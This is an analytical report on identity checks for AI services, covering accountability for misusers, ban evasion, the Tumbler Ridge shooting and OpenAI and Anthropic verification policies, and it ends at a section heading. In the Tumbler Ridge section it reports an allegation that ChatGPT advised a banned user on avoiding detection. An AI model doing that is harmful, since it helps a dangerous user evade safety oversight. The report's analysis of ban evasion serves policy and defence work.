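# Identity verification for AI access and the accountability of people who misuse AI

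## What has to happen before an AI misuser faces consequences?

Identity verification means checking that a person is who they claim to be, usually by comparing a government ID with a live photograph. Banks do it under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require them to identify customers, assess their risk, keep records and watch for suspicious activity. Companies that sell access to AI models have mostly asked for less. Often an email address is enough to open an account, so someone banned for attempting fraud or planning violence may open another. Whether identity checks would lead to consequences for that person depends on what else has to happen before misuse is punished.

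In older kinds of delegated wrongdoing, it is usually easier to identify who gave the order. If a manager orders a bookkeeper to falsify the accounts, the bookkeeper knows who gave the order and can testify to it. An AI assistant takes orders from whoever is typing, and the only trace of that person may be an address at a free email service. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026) uses the term "thin identity" for the missing link between an AI system's actions and the human behind them, and compares it to the link that know-your-customer (KYC) rules provide for bank transfers. A court can't begin to decide whether that human is liable until somebody has named them. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib focus mainly on autonomous AI agents, and they don't think naming the human is enough, because the person may be abroad, dead, impossible to find, or too poor for a damages award to matter.

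### The five steps

Punishing an AI misuser through the courts requires five things: someone detects the misuse, someone traces it to a person, the provider refers the case to the police or the police contact the provider, the suspect is within legal reach, and a prosecutor brings charges and wins a conviction.

Detection is mostly the provider's job. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that scan for signs of violence or other rule-breaking, and trained staff who then read the flagged conversations in context. Nobody can count the misuse that such systems miss, so any figure for the probability of detection, the first in the chain, is guesswork.

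Attribution means establishing which person carried out an act recorded under an account, and providers often do not get that far. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) gives the abusers of its Claude models internal labels, "Generative Threat Groups". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network "apparently located in Cambodia" and a "likely Russia-origin" influence operation. Such findings are enough to justify closing a batch of accounts, but a prosecutor needs a specific defendant to charge.

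Then someone has to tell the police. OpenAI does so when conversations point to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and says that most enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only the company and the user. This judgement can go badly wrong. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes chief executive Sam Altman's apology to the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge for not reporting an account that OpenAI had already banned. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no count of the arrests or charges that followed, and no figures from an earlier quarter for comparison.

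Child sexual abuse material goes through a separate and far busier channel. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house that passes reports on to the police. The number of people reported may be lower, since OpenAI can file several reports about one user. Still, the two channels differ so much in volume that a single "chance of referral" for all AI misuse would mean very little. Someone who uploads abuse images is probably much more likely to be reported to the police than someone who drafts phishing emails.

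Police can also start the process themselves by requesting a user's records from the AI company. Under OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests, which took effect in January, US investigators need at least a subpoena for subscriber records (names, contact details, payment data and connection logs) and a warrant for conversations. Requests to OpenAI for non-content data rose from 57 in the second half of 2024 to 224 in the second half of 2025, of which 146 led to disclosure, and then to 620 in the first half of 2026. These totals don't show how many people misused AI, because police may want a suspect's chat history for a crime that didn't involve AI.

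A request must also "unambiguously identify" the account. That is easy when the police already have a suspect, as when the FBI got a warrant for a known man's prompts to the chatbot Grok (Stanford Center for Internet and Society (CIS), 2026). It is much harder when they have a prompt and need to find out who wrote it. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* covers an early request of that kind, from US child-abuse investigators. Stanford CIS (2025) asked how OpenAI could search for a prompt without knowing which account to look in, and how far back it could search.

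The next obstacle is national borders, because police outside the US may have to go through a mutual legal assistance treaty, a formal route by which one government asks another for evidence. Sometimes a referral reaches another country more easily. Rijo relays a press report about a Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his young son and attacking the police. According to the report, OpenAI alerted the FBI, which sent the details to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet. He denies guilt through his lawyer, who objects that OpenAI handed over his queries without ChatGPT's replies. The case got through four of the steps, but the allegation is still unproven.

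### Consequences short of a conviction

Most consequences for misusers require only part of this chain. The mildest is refusal, which doesn't require the provider to know who is asking. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT declined to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. After a refusal, the user can still reword the request or try another model.

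Next come interruptions. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several of them. For requests for child abuse material, Kumari, in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, gives the pause as 24 hours, with longer restrictions, closure and police reports for repeat offenders. (Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* disputes the 24 hours and says that OpenAI has set no standard period.)

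AI providers deactivate accounts in large numbers. Anthropic banned 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The number of people behind those accounts may be smaller, because one person can hold many accounts, and closing one does not by itself prevent that person from opening another.

A person-level ban would exclude someone whatever account they use. OpenAI says it aims at something like this, and that its response to a bannable offence may include "banning other accounts of the same user" and trying to stop them from opening new ones. To do that, the company has to recognise when accounts belong to the same person, but it doesn't have to know the person's name.

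To go further, the provider needs a court. A victim or the provider can sue for damages or an order to stop, but they need to find someone to sue. OpenAI has a separate procedure for litigants who want user data, and it notifies the user before disclosure where the law allows (OpenAI, 2026). Only a criminal prosecution can lead to prison, and it requires all five steps.

### What a provider knows without checking ID

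OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the user's name, contact information, date of birth, payment details and transaction history, along with IP addresses, device identifiers, times of use and everything the user types or uploads. The name and birth date are normally whatever the user chose to enter. The other items vary widely in how reliably they can be traced to a person.

| Data | Where it can lead | Why it can fail |
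|---|---|---|
| Email address | The email provider's own records, such as a recovery number | Free to create under a false name |
| Phone number | A mobile operator's subscriber | Prepaid SIM cards, rented or borrowed numbers |
| Payment card | A bank that has identified its customer | Stolen or prepaid cards; free accounts need none |
| IP address | An internet provider's subscriber and a rough location | Whole households and offices share one; a virtual private network (VPN) hides it |
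| Device identifier | Other accounts used on the same device | Carries no name; changes with a new device |
| Conversation logs | Whatever users reveal about their life, work or plans | Users can lie, write fiction or delete chats |

The payment card is probably the strongest single piece of identifying evidence, because a bank has already done the identity check that the AI company did not do. An IP address alone is weak evidence, but investigators who combine it with login times, a phone number and a conversation in which the user mentions an employer may have a name within days. Even a perfect match identifies only the account holder, who may not have been the person using the account. OpenAI's government-request policy allows for this possibility when it mentions compromised accounts.

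The data may also be gone by the time police ask for it. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days unless it has a legal or safety reason to keep them, though it may keep data from banned accounts for longer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that for the API, which developers use to connect their own software to a model, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none. Police can ask OpenAI to preserve records for 90 days and then for another 90, but this only helps if the records still exist when they ask.

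It therefore helps to distinguish three kinds of access. Anonymous access means using a service with no persistent account or identifier linked to the user. Using ChatGPT without signing in comes close, though the browser still sends an IP address. Business Today notes that such users may also see warnings about abuse material, but they have no account to suspend.

Pseudonymous access means using a persistent account that the provider has not tied to a verified legal identity. Pseudonymous users range from people who pay with their own credit card, whom anyone able to get a subpoena can identify, to people who use a throwaway email address and a VPN.

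Verified access means the provider has checked who the user is. Logging in with a password or an API key doesn't count. Ansari examined four large vendors and describes what they do as "authenticated account identity and request tracing, not full regulatory KYC" (the know-your-customer checks that banks run). The vendors can tell which customer's account sent a request. He also explains that bank-style checks fit API access awkwardly because KYC proposals for computing power were meant for a few large customers renting hardware for long training runs, whereas API requests are small, constant and often generated by software. Some providers now require documents from some users, however.

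### How the odds multiply

The chance that a given act of misuse ends in punishment by a court is the product of five conditional probabilities:

P(punishment) = P(detection) × P(attribution) × P(referral or police request) × P(legal reach) × P(charge and conviction)

Each factor after the first is the probability that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps have succeeded. For example, P(legal reach) is the chance that a suspect is within legal reach given that someone has detected the misuse, attributed it and reported it to the police. The order can vary, since a provider may refer an account to the police before they identify the person behind it. The multiplication still works in a different order, but the individual probabilities would change.

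Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the provider detects half of all misuse, attribution succeeds in 30% of detected cases, 20% of those reach the police, 40% of those involve a suspect within reach, and half of those end in conviction:

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.006, or 0.6%

If identity checks raised attribution from 0.3 to 0.9, the share of misusers who face consequences would triple, but only to 1.8%. Even perfect attribution would bring it to just 2%, because the other four factors multiply to 0.02. If attribution were 0.9 and the provider also referred more cases, raising referral from 0.2 to 0.6, the share would reach 5.4%.

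Tripling the referral rate alone would also have given 1.8%, because the rates are multiplied together. Which rate to raise depends on how far each can still rise and how hard it is to raise, and a provider could refer more cases without asking any user for a passport. If the rate at any step is close to zero, gains at the other steps make little difference. For example, a perfect copy of a suspect's passport won't help a prosecutor if the suspect lives in a country that won't investigate or extradite.

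The example treats the steps as independent, but they can affect one another. A provider that holds a verified name might be more willing to call the police. Misusers who know that the company has their passport details might behave, or might move to a service that monitors less closely, where they are less likely to be detected. No published figures give the real values, so the example can only show how the steps combine.

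### Two different claims

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance (2025)* argues for identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power, and promises access that is "traceable, auditable, and revocable". Applied to ordinary AI accounts, that promise implies both that verification makes bans effective and that it makes prosecution possible, two claims that are easy to confuse.

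For a ban to work, the provider has to recognise the banned user when they return. It can use any marker that is unique to the person and hard to replace, and in principle it could store that marker without a name or address. The provider also has to check every new account, or the banned person will return through an unchecked one. A ban doesn't involve a court, so it doesn't matter whether the user lives in Ohio or in a country with no extradition treaty.

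A prosecutor needs a suspect's name and location, logs that still exist, and evidence that the suspect, rather than a relative or a thief with the password, typed the prompts. A passport scan from the day the account opened provides the name and may help police find the person, but it doesn't show who was typing eight months later.

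## Do banned users return under new accounts?

A ban has little effect on a user who needs only another email address to open a new account. Economists studied this problem in the early years of online forums and auction sites. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked how well strangers can cooperate if anyone can shed a bad reputation by taking a new name, and who bears the burden of preventing it.

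One of their examples is a woman who joined an online chat group about eating disorders and made up a disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy. When the members found out, they chased her away. She turned up in other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, which banished her too. At last report she was telling another group that she was dying of AIDS.

### Why cheap new identities weaken bans

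Friedman and Resnick model the problem as a game that strangers play repeatedly. Each round pairs the players at random, and each player cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, they get 1 point each, and if both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave for good, and the same number of newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done.

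If nobody can change names, a simple rule can keep everyone honest: cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last time, and cheat anyone who broke it. Breaking the rule once earns 2 points instead of 1, a gain of 1 point. In the next round the partner retaliates, and the cheat gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2 points. (Cheating again would soften the blow, but it would also earn another round of punishment.) The loss only happens if the cheat is still playing, which has a probability of 1 − α. So cheating doesn't pay as long as

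2 × (1 − α) ≥ 1, which means α ≤ 1/2

The average player stays for 1/α rounds, so the rule works if people expect to stay for at least two.

This fails when players can change names for free. A player can cheat, take a new name before the next round, and meet another trusting partner. The cheater earns 2 points every time, and nobody can punish them because they look exactly like a newcomer.

The usual remedy is to treat all newcomers badly. Established players take advantage of them for a while, and only those who put up with it earn better treatment. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues." It gives people a reason to protect the name they have, since they would be treated badly again under a new one, but unfortunately it also penalizes honest newcomers.

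In theory, a cleverer rule can avoid this by punishing newcomers only if an established player cheated in the previous round. But then a single player who is malicious or presses the wrong key can get every newcomer punished. Friedman and Resnick prove that once a small share of players are malicious or make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than distrusting every newcomer does.

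They also describe a support group of about 400 parents of premature babies that started verifying its members after a scam. The parents agreed to give a coordinator proof that they had a premature child. The atmosphere of suspicion put off some newcomers, and some existing members stopped posting.

For an AI service, the dues might be an ID check, a deposit, a waiting period, or weaker features for new accounts. Friedman and Resnick prefer fees to long registration forms because somebody receives the fee, whereas the time spent on forms is lost. But a fee drives away people who would benefit only a little from the service. They also think that abolishing anonymity would do harm, for example to people who discuss a stigmatised disease online. They propose an anonymous certificate that each person can get only once, so that a service could keep banned people out without learning their names.

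I would not carry the proof straight over to ChatGPT, though.

In Friedman and Resnick's game, nobody can tell a returning cheat from a newcomer. A banned ChatGPT user who comes back with a new email address may still use the same phone, internet connection and payment card, and ask about the same subjects. A company that recognises these signs can challenge the people it suspects and leave other newcomers alone. It can also ban people itself, whereas the players in the game have only each other to enforce the rules.

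### When does misuse pay?

Suppose a misuser gains g each time they misuse a service, the provider bans them with probability p after each misuse, and a new account costs them c. Each misuse then has an expected cost of p × c, so misuse pays while

g > p × c

If each misuse has a 20% chance of getting the account banned, an account lasts for five misuses on average. A $2 account therefore adds $0.40 to the cost of each misuse, and someone who gains $0.50 each time will carry on. If a new account costs $200, they would need to gain $40 from each misuse to break even.

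Let c be the cost of each attempt to re-register. An ID check raises c for banned users who would need somebody else's documents, but only up to the black-market price of a ready-made account. Recognising returning users also makes it more expensive for them to get back in. If the provider blocks a fraction r of their attempts, they will need 1/(1 − r) attempts on average, so a new account will cost them c/(1 − r). Blocking 90% of attempts raises the cost of a $2 account to $20, and blocking 99% raises it to $200. Honest newcomers pay nothing extra unless the system mistakes them for someone else. These estimates are too high if a misuser can find one disguise that works and keep using it.

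People can also learn from a ban how to avoid the next one. If a misuser works out what the filters catch and p, the chance of being caught, falls to 0.05, the risk of losing a $200 account deters only misuse worth less than $10 to them.

All of this applies to spammers and fraudsters, who weigh the price of an account against what they can earn with it. Someone planning to kill people may not care what an account costs, and may need to get back in only once.

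### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account and told nobody. Its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), later wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

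Some OpenAI staff apparently disagreed. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that members of the safety team had urged the company to alert the authorities. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the people suing OpenAI allege that two employees who reviewed the account found the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

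Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. Mother Jones reports that she did so soon after the ban, told ChatGPT about it, and received advice on how to avoid being flagged again. She reportedly kept discussing violence there for about eight months, until the day of the attack. The magazine relies on three anonymous sources and chat material its reporter reviewed. Its parent organisation is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason for some caution. The basic order of events has better support because Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* quotes a federal judge who says Van Rootselaar created the second account after the June 2025 removal.

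On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. Another 27 people were injured.

OpenAI already had a system for catching banned users who tried to open new accounts, including people banned for violence. O'Leary admitted that the system had missed this user's second account, which OpenAI discovered only "after the name of the Tumbler Ridge perpetrator was released publicly" and then passed to the police. She promised to improve the system and focus on the most dangerous offenders, but did not explain why it had failed.

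O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. Some months before her letter, the company had loosened its criteria for referral so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. She doesn't say whether anyone reviewed old bans under the new criteria. If reviewers had done so before February, they might have reported Van Rootselaar without finding her second account.

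### Did OpenAI tell banned users how to come back?

One of the lawsuits concerns Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived the shooting with catastrophic injuries. According to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting*, the lawyers argue that the June 2025 ban was a one-off deactivation, which users could get around by following OpenAI's own guidance. They quote instructions for registering again "immediately" with another email address or, failing that, "an email sub-address", a variation on an existing address that delivers to the same inbox, so the user doesn't need a second email account.

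Mother Jones attributes this text to a help article called "Why Was My OpenAI Account Deactivated?", whereas the complaint attributes it to customer-service emails. The text refers to "deleted" accounts. If that means accounts that users had closed themselves, OpenAI was giving ordinary customer support, and the text is weak evidence of how it treated people it had banned for violence. If support staff sent the same text to banned users, the allegation is much more serious.

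In a June 2026 version of the help article, OpenAI explains why it deactivates accounts and how to appeal, and does not tell anyone to open a new one. That version doesn't show what the company was telling people a year earlier. When the families sued, an OpenAI spokesperson declined to discuss the specific allegations but told Mother Jones that the company has "a zero-tolerance policy" on using its tools to assist violence and had already strengthened its safeguards. In an April statement to Global News, OpenAI listed better detection of repeat violators among the improvements.

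Letting people register again helps those who were banned unfairly. Some bans are mistakes, and OpenAI's article acknowledges that someone else may have hijacked a banned account. A person who loses an account unfairly can probably get a new one in minutes now. If bans applied to people rather than accounts, their only way back would be an appeal, so the appeals process would have to be much better than it needs to be now, when most users can ignore it.

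The complaints also claim that the shooter used a real name. Neither OpenAI nor a court has confirmed this, but whether an ID check would have helped depends heavily on it.

### Where the lawsuits stand

Families of several victims sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in federal court in San Francisco in April 2026, with claims including negligence and a defective product. The Gebala family also argues that ChatGPT was in effect practising psychology without a licence. On that theory, OpenAI had a duty to warn under *Tarasoff*, a California precedent about therapists whose patients threaten other people.

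Witnesses to the shooting filed thirty more suits around the start of September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation and said the province intended to join the litigation. The province and the local school district have since sued.

OpenAI responded that month with dozens of motions to dismiss, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026) reports that the company's lawyers argued that any case belonged in British Columbia.

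In November OpenAI asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to dismiss all 41 suits. According to Infobae, which relays a report by The Logic, OpenAI argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that it had no duty to call the police. It also argues that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that ChatGPT is an online service rather than the kind of tangible product that product-liability law covers.

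OpenAI also argues that Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, and that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. These figures start months before the ban, so they can't cover only the second account. They may help OpenAI argue that nobody could have foreseen this particular attack, but they don't show how a user it had banned for violent content was still sending messages in November.

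On 3 December Corley refused to keep the chat logs secret. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she allowed only narrow redactions, including of advice on making weapons. OpenAI had cited the ongoing police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked her to seal anything. She set the release for 8 December. A hearing on moving the cases to Canada was due on 17 December.

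Corley ruled on secrecy and has not decided whether OpenAI was negligent. If she accepts that OpenAI owed the victims no duty, the cases could end without any court considering whether it should have kept Van Rootselaar out. The chat logs may not resolve that question either, because they show what Van Rootselaar typed but not necessarily the email address, device or phone number behind each account.

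### Would an ID check have changed the outcome?

Van Rootselaar died in the attack, so there was nobody left to prosecute. An ID check could only have made a difference by helping to prevent the shooting.

OpenAI would have needed to check her identity on both accounts to keep her off ChatGPT. It could have linked a passport scan from the second account to the ban only if it had a reliable name or face from the first. Her age would also have complicated the check. She may still have been 17 when OpenAI banned her, and Corley says she identified herself as a minor. Some teenagers have no government ID, so a strict ID requirement would shut out many who had done nothing wrong.

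OpenAI may have been able to recognise her without any ID. If she gave her real name on both accounts, as the complaints may be read to suggest, comparing names would have produced a match, and her name is unusual enough that there would have been few false ones. OpenAI found the second account within 16 days of the shooting, after her name became public. This suggests that something in its records could connect her to the account, although the police may also have supplied an email address or phone number. A sub-address would have been even easier to match, because it contains the original address.

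So OpenAI may already have had the data it needed to link the two accounts, and the fault may lie in how its system used that data. An ID check feeds into the same kind of system, and two matching passports on file don't help if nobody compares them. But if the two accounts had different names, addresses and devices, an ID check on both could have linked them when nothing else would.

The company could also have caught the second account by its contents. If Mother Jones is right, Van Rootselaar spent months discussing weapons and mass killings there. The company could have detected that without knowing who she was, and a second ban would at least have given reviewers another chance to call the police.

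A referral in June 2025 looks like the most important missed opportunity. It would have brought people outside OpenAI into the case eight months before the attack, whether or not OpenAI caught her when she came back. According to O'Leary, OpenAI would refer the case today based on the information its reviewers had then. Of the five steps to punishment, detection had worked and attribution might have been easy, but the case went no further because OpenAI didn't refer it. A verified name would have helped only if it had made OpenAI more willing to report her or helped the police find her afterwards.

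Nobody can say whether the police would have prevented the shooting. It is also unclear whether a ban would have prevented it, even if it had kept her off ChatGPT for good. She could have used another chatbot or planned the attack without one. Threat assessment experts told Mother Jones that perpetrators often get past tech companies' restrictions and continue refining their plans.

A stalking lawsuit from 2026 involves a different failure. OpenAI reportedly deactivated a user's account and restored it the next day. If that is what happened, the user had no need to re-register, and neither an ID check nor better matching would have kept them out, because OpenAI itself let them back in.

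### How often do banned users come back?

The Tumbler Ridge case alone can't show how common re-registration is. O'Leary gave Solomon no figure for how many banned users open new accounts or how many of them OpenAI's system catches. Without those figures, it's unclear whether the case was a rare miss by a system that usually works, or was one of many returns and was discovered only because the user committed a massacre.

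A company's count of returning users would include only those it recognises, so it would leave out the ones who escape detection, who matter most. If the count went up, that might mean that more people were coming back or that the company had got better at spotting them. A company could learn more by taking a sample of banned users whom it has identified by some independent means, such as police records, and looking for their other accounts. OpenAI did this for one person in February 2026 and found an account that its own system had missed.

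## Who has to prove their identity to use AI services today?

Most people who use ChatGPT or Claude have never shown an ID to OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI asks for one mainly when a business wants certain models or features, or when a security researcher wants a model that refuses less. Anthropic asks mainly when an account looks suspicious. Both companies have changed their rules since they started.

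### OpenAI's checks

OpenAI introduced a "verified organization" status for API customers in April 2025. Each organisation's representative had to present a passport or other official ID, heise online reported in *AI access only with verification*. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), the ID had to come from a country that OpenAI's API supports and could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said that "a small minority of developers" were deliberately breaking its usage policies, and that it wanted to reduce unsafe use while keeping advanced models available to everyone else.

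The models already on sale didn't require verification, so a developer who was misusing one could continue without it. Verification gave access to newer features. According to an early help page quoted in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Need verification for o3 streaming despite being Tier 5?*, verified organisations could stream answers from the o3 model, receiving the text as the model produced it, and read summaries of the model's reasoning. Denis_Pronto, in *O3 model fails to work and requires verification*, hit the same restriction in another company's software, and a reply quotes a version of the help page that adds OpenAI's image generator.

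The link between streaming and misuse isn't obvious, and one developer in the forum thread complained that OpenAI had given no reason to think streaming was riskier. Part of the explanation may be that reasoning summaries could help a competitor train a copycat model, but that is a guess. Another developer, in Poland, got stuck because their ID and driving licence existed only on a phone and OpenAI wanted a physical card.

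By October 2026 OpenAI had split verification into a business check and an identity check, according to its *API Organization Verification*. The business check covers the organisation's legal name, address, registration number and official documents. The identity check requires a person's physical government ID and sometimes a selfie. Some products require one check and some require both. Advertisers need only the business check.

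The limit on reusing an ID looks stricter now. One person can verify only one account or organisation, with no mention of 90 days, and OpenAI may block access after repeated attempts. To enforce this, OpenAI or its contractor must keep some record of who has already verified. OpenAI could also use that record to identify a banned customer who returns with the same passport, but it doesn't say whether it does.

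OpenAI's current help page doesn't list what verification unlocks. Customers who fail verification keep the access they already had. OpenAI says nobody can manually override the result, and it won't give details of a decision.

Ordinary users occasionally have to prove their identity too. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that the company sometimes needs a government ID to confirm that a user is eligible, and that it makes no exceptions. OpenAI also screens new sign-ups against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists through Persona, an identity-checking company. This kind of screening can rely on the name a user types in, and would then miss anyone who gave a false one.

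OpenAI checks individuals most strictly for Daybreak, also known as Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives approved security researchers models with fewer restrictions on hacking-related work. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID check, know-your-customer checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Individual members must also log in with a hardware security key, a small device holding a credential that nobody can copy to another machine.

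The ID check connects a person to the account, and the key makes it harder for anyone else to get in, because a thief with only the password can't log in. Both would help a prosecutor prove who was typing, but the owner can still lend someone the key or leave a computer unlocked.

OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and told their owners to apply again. OpenAI says in its application form for businesses that it doesn't expect the extra identification to prevent all misuse.

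### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for ID in April 2026, and its descriptions of who gets asked have varied. A spokesperson first said the checks applied to a small number of cases with signs of "potentially fraudulent or abusive behaviour", according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that in June, a spokesperson described the checks as a way for users to appeal when Anthropic has flagged their account but not banned it. Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, is broader than either statement. It mentions access to "certain capabilities" and "routine platform integrity checks", which could include people who have done nothing suspicious.

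To verify their identity, users need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. According to the privacy policy quoted in Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*, Anthropic collects an image of the ID and the information on it, including the ID number and date of birth. SC Media reports that the data collected also includes a facial geometry template, a set of measurements that software derives from a face.

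These terms took effect on 8 July and apply only to consumer accounts, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. They do not cover business plans or the API. By the end of August, however, Anthropic had updated its help page to include a separate check for organisations. The person completing it provides the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, along with their own ID.

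Persona collects and holds the images. Anthropic says that its staff can view them on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but that it doesn't copy or store them itself. It also says that it decides how long Persona keeps them, but CyberInsider found no retention period in the privacy policy for IDs, selfies, videos or face templates. In the earlier version of the help page, Anthropic said that Persona had to delete data within limits Anthropic had set. The August version no longer contains that sentence.

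This has already led to a lawsuit. *Anthropic Hit With BIPA Suit Over Facial Data Disclosures* (Hanson, 2026) reports on a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic broke an Illinois biometric privacy law by failing to tell users in writing how long it would keep their face scans.

Anthropic doesn't say whether it uses verification data to recognise banned people. In one place, its help page promises to use the data only to confirm who someone is, and in another it adds "legal and safety obligations". A search for banned users would fit the second description better than the first. In Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, analysts expect the checks to make it easier to link users with their activity, but this is a prediction from outside the company.

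Some people have lost their accounts after verifying their identity. The Insider's Russian-language article *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* describes a user in New Zealand, where Claude is available, whose account Anthropic suspended right after they verified with a Russian passport. Another user banned after verifying seems to have been in Russia, where Claude is not officially available. Both stories come from social media, and The Insider could not establish why either user was banned. In the earlier help page, Anthropic listed repeated policy violations, unsupported locations and being under 18 among its grounds for a ban after verification, so an ID check may well lead to bans unrelated to misuse.

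### Google, Microsoft and xAI

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud platform. When OpenAI launched its identity check, IT Brew (2025) noted that Azure let each customer set access permissions and that Microsoft's login system connected to the identity systems businesses already use. Google offered administrators controls over its Gemini app. Controls like these may let an employer identify which employee sent a prompt. They rely on the employer knowing its own staff, so Microsoft and Google don't have to check employees' identity documents. Either company may have added ID checks since April 2025.

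The evidence about xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is indirect. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Not Just A Selfie* (2026) summarises a lawsuit over photos that users upload to Grok. According to the complaint, xAI says in its privacy policy that it does not "aim" to collect biometric scans. A routine selfie check would be hard to reconcile with that policy, though a document-only check would not be.

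### What happens during a check

A typical remote check goes like this:

1. The user photographs an ID. Software looks for signs of tampering and reads the name, date of birth and document number.
2. The user takes a live photograph or a short video. The software tries to distinguish a live face from a printed picture, a mask or a recording.
3. The software converts the live photograph and the portrait on the ID into two templates and measures how similar they are. This is a one-to-one match.
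4. If the similarity is above a set threshold and nothing else looks wrong, the system approves the user. Otherwise it rejects them, offers another attempt or sends the case to a human reviewer.
5. The provider or its contractor records the decision, and may keep the images and the template.

Raising the threshold makes the system less likely to accept people who merely resemble the portrait, but more likely to reject people who have aged or grown a beard since it was taken.

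A one-to-one match shows only that the person holding the phone looks like the person on the ID, so a banned user with their own genuine passport will pass. To keep that person out, the provider also has to compare each new user with everyone it has banned, which is a one-to-many search.

The simplest way to catch a banned user who returns is to search for their document number. Two people almost never share one, so false alarms should be rare. But a banned user can switch from a passport to a driving licence, or renew the passport and get a new number. A search by face would still find them, but it produces far more false alarms.

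Suppose that a provider has the faces of 100,000 banned people, and that any two strangers have a one-in-a-million chance of matching by mistake. That sounds very accurate. But an innocent newcomer has to get through 100,000 comparisons without a mistake, so their chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.095, or 9.5%

If 10 million people who have never been banned sign up, the system will wrongly flag about 950,000 of them. If 10,000 banned people also try to return and the system catches 95% of them, it will correctly flag 9,500. About 99 out of every 100 people flagged will therefore never have been banned.

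The provider could reduce this by using a much stricter threshold or by comparing newcomers only with banned people who have the same date of birth. If the 100,000 banned people's birth dates are spread evenly over 40 years, or about 14,600 dates, each newcomer would be compared with roughly seven people.

| Search | Comparisons per newcomer | Chance of a false match | False flags in 10 million sign-ups |
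|---|---|---|---|
| All banned faces, error rate of 1 in a million | 100,000 | 9.5% | 950,000 |
| All banned faces, error rate of 1 in 100 million | 100,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| Same date of birth only, error rate of 1 in a million | About 7 | 0.0007% | About 70 |

The stricter threshold will make the system miss more of the banned people who return. Filtering by birth date works very well when they use their own documents but fails when they use another person's, since the birth date will probably be different. These figures also assume that each comparison is independent, whereas real errors cluster. For example, the identical twin of a banned user might get flagged every time.

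For now, the bigger problem is that the list of banned faces would be nearly empty, because a provider only has a verified face for someone it checked before the ban, and most users are never checked. Anthropic's mass bans of early 2025 came before it started asking Claude users for ID. A banned Claude user who opens a new account today may not have to verify their identity until that account also attracts attention.

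### One ID for a whole company

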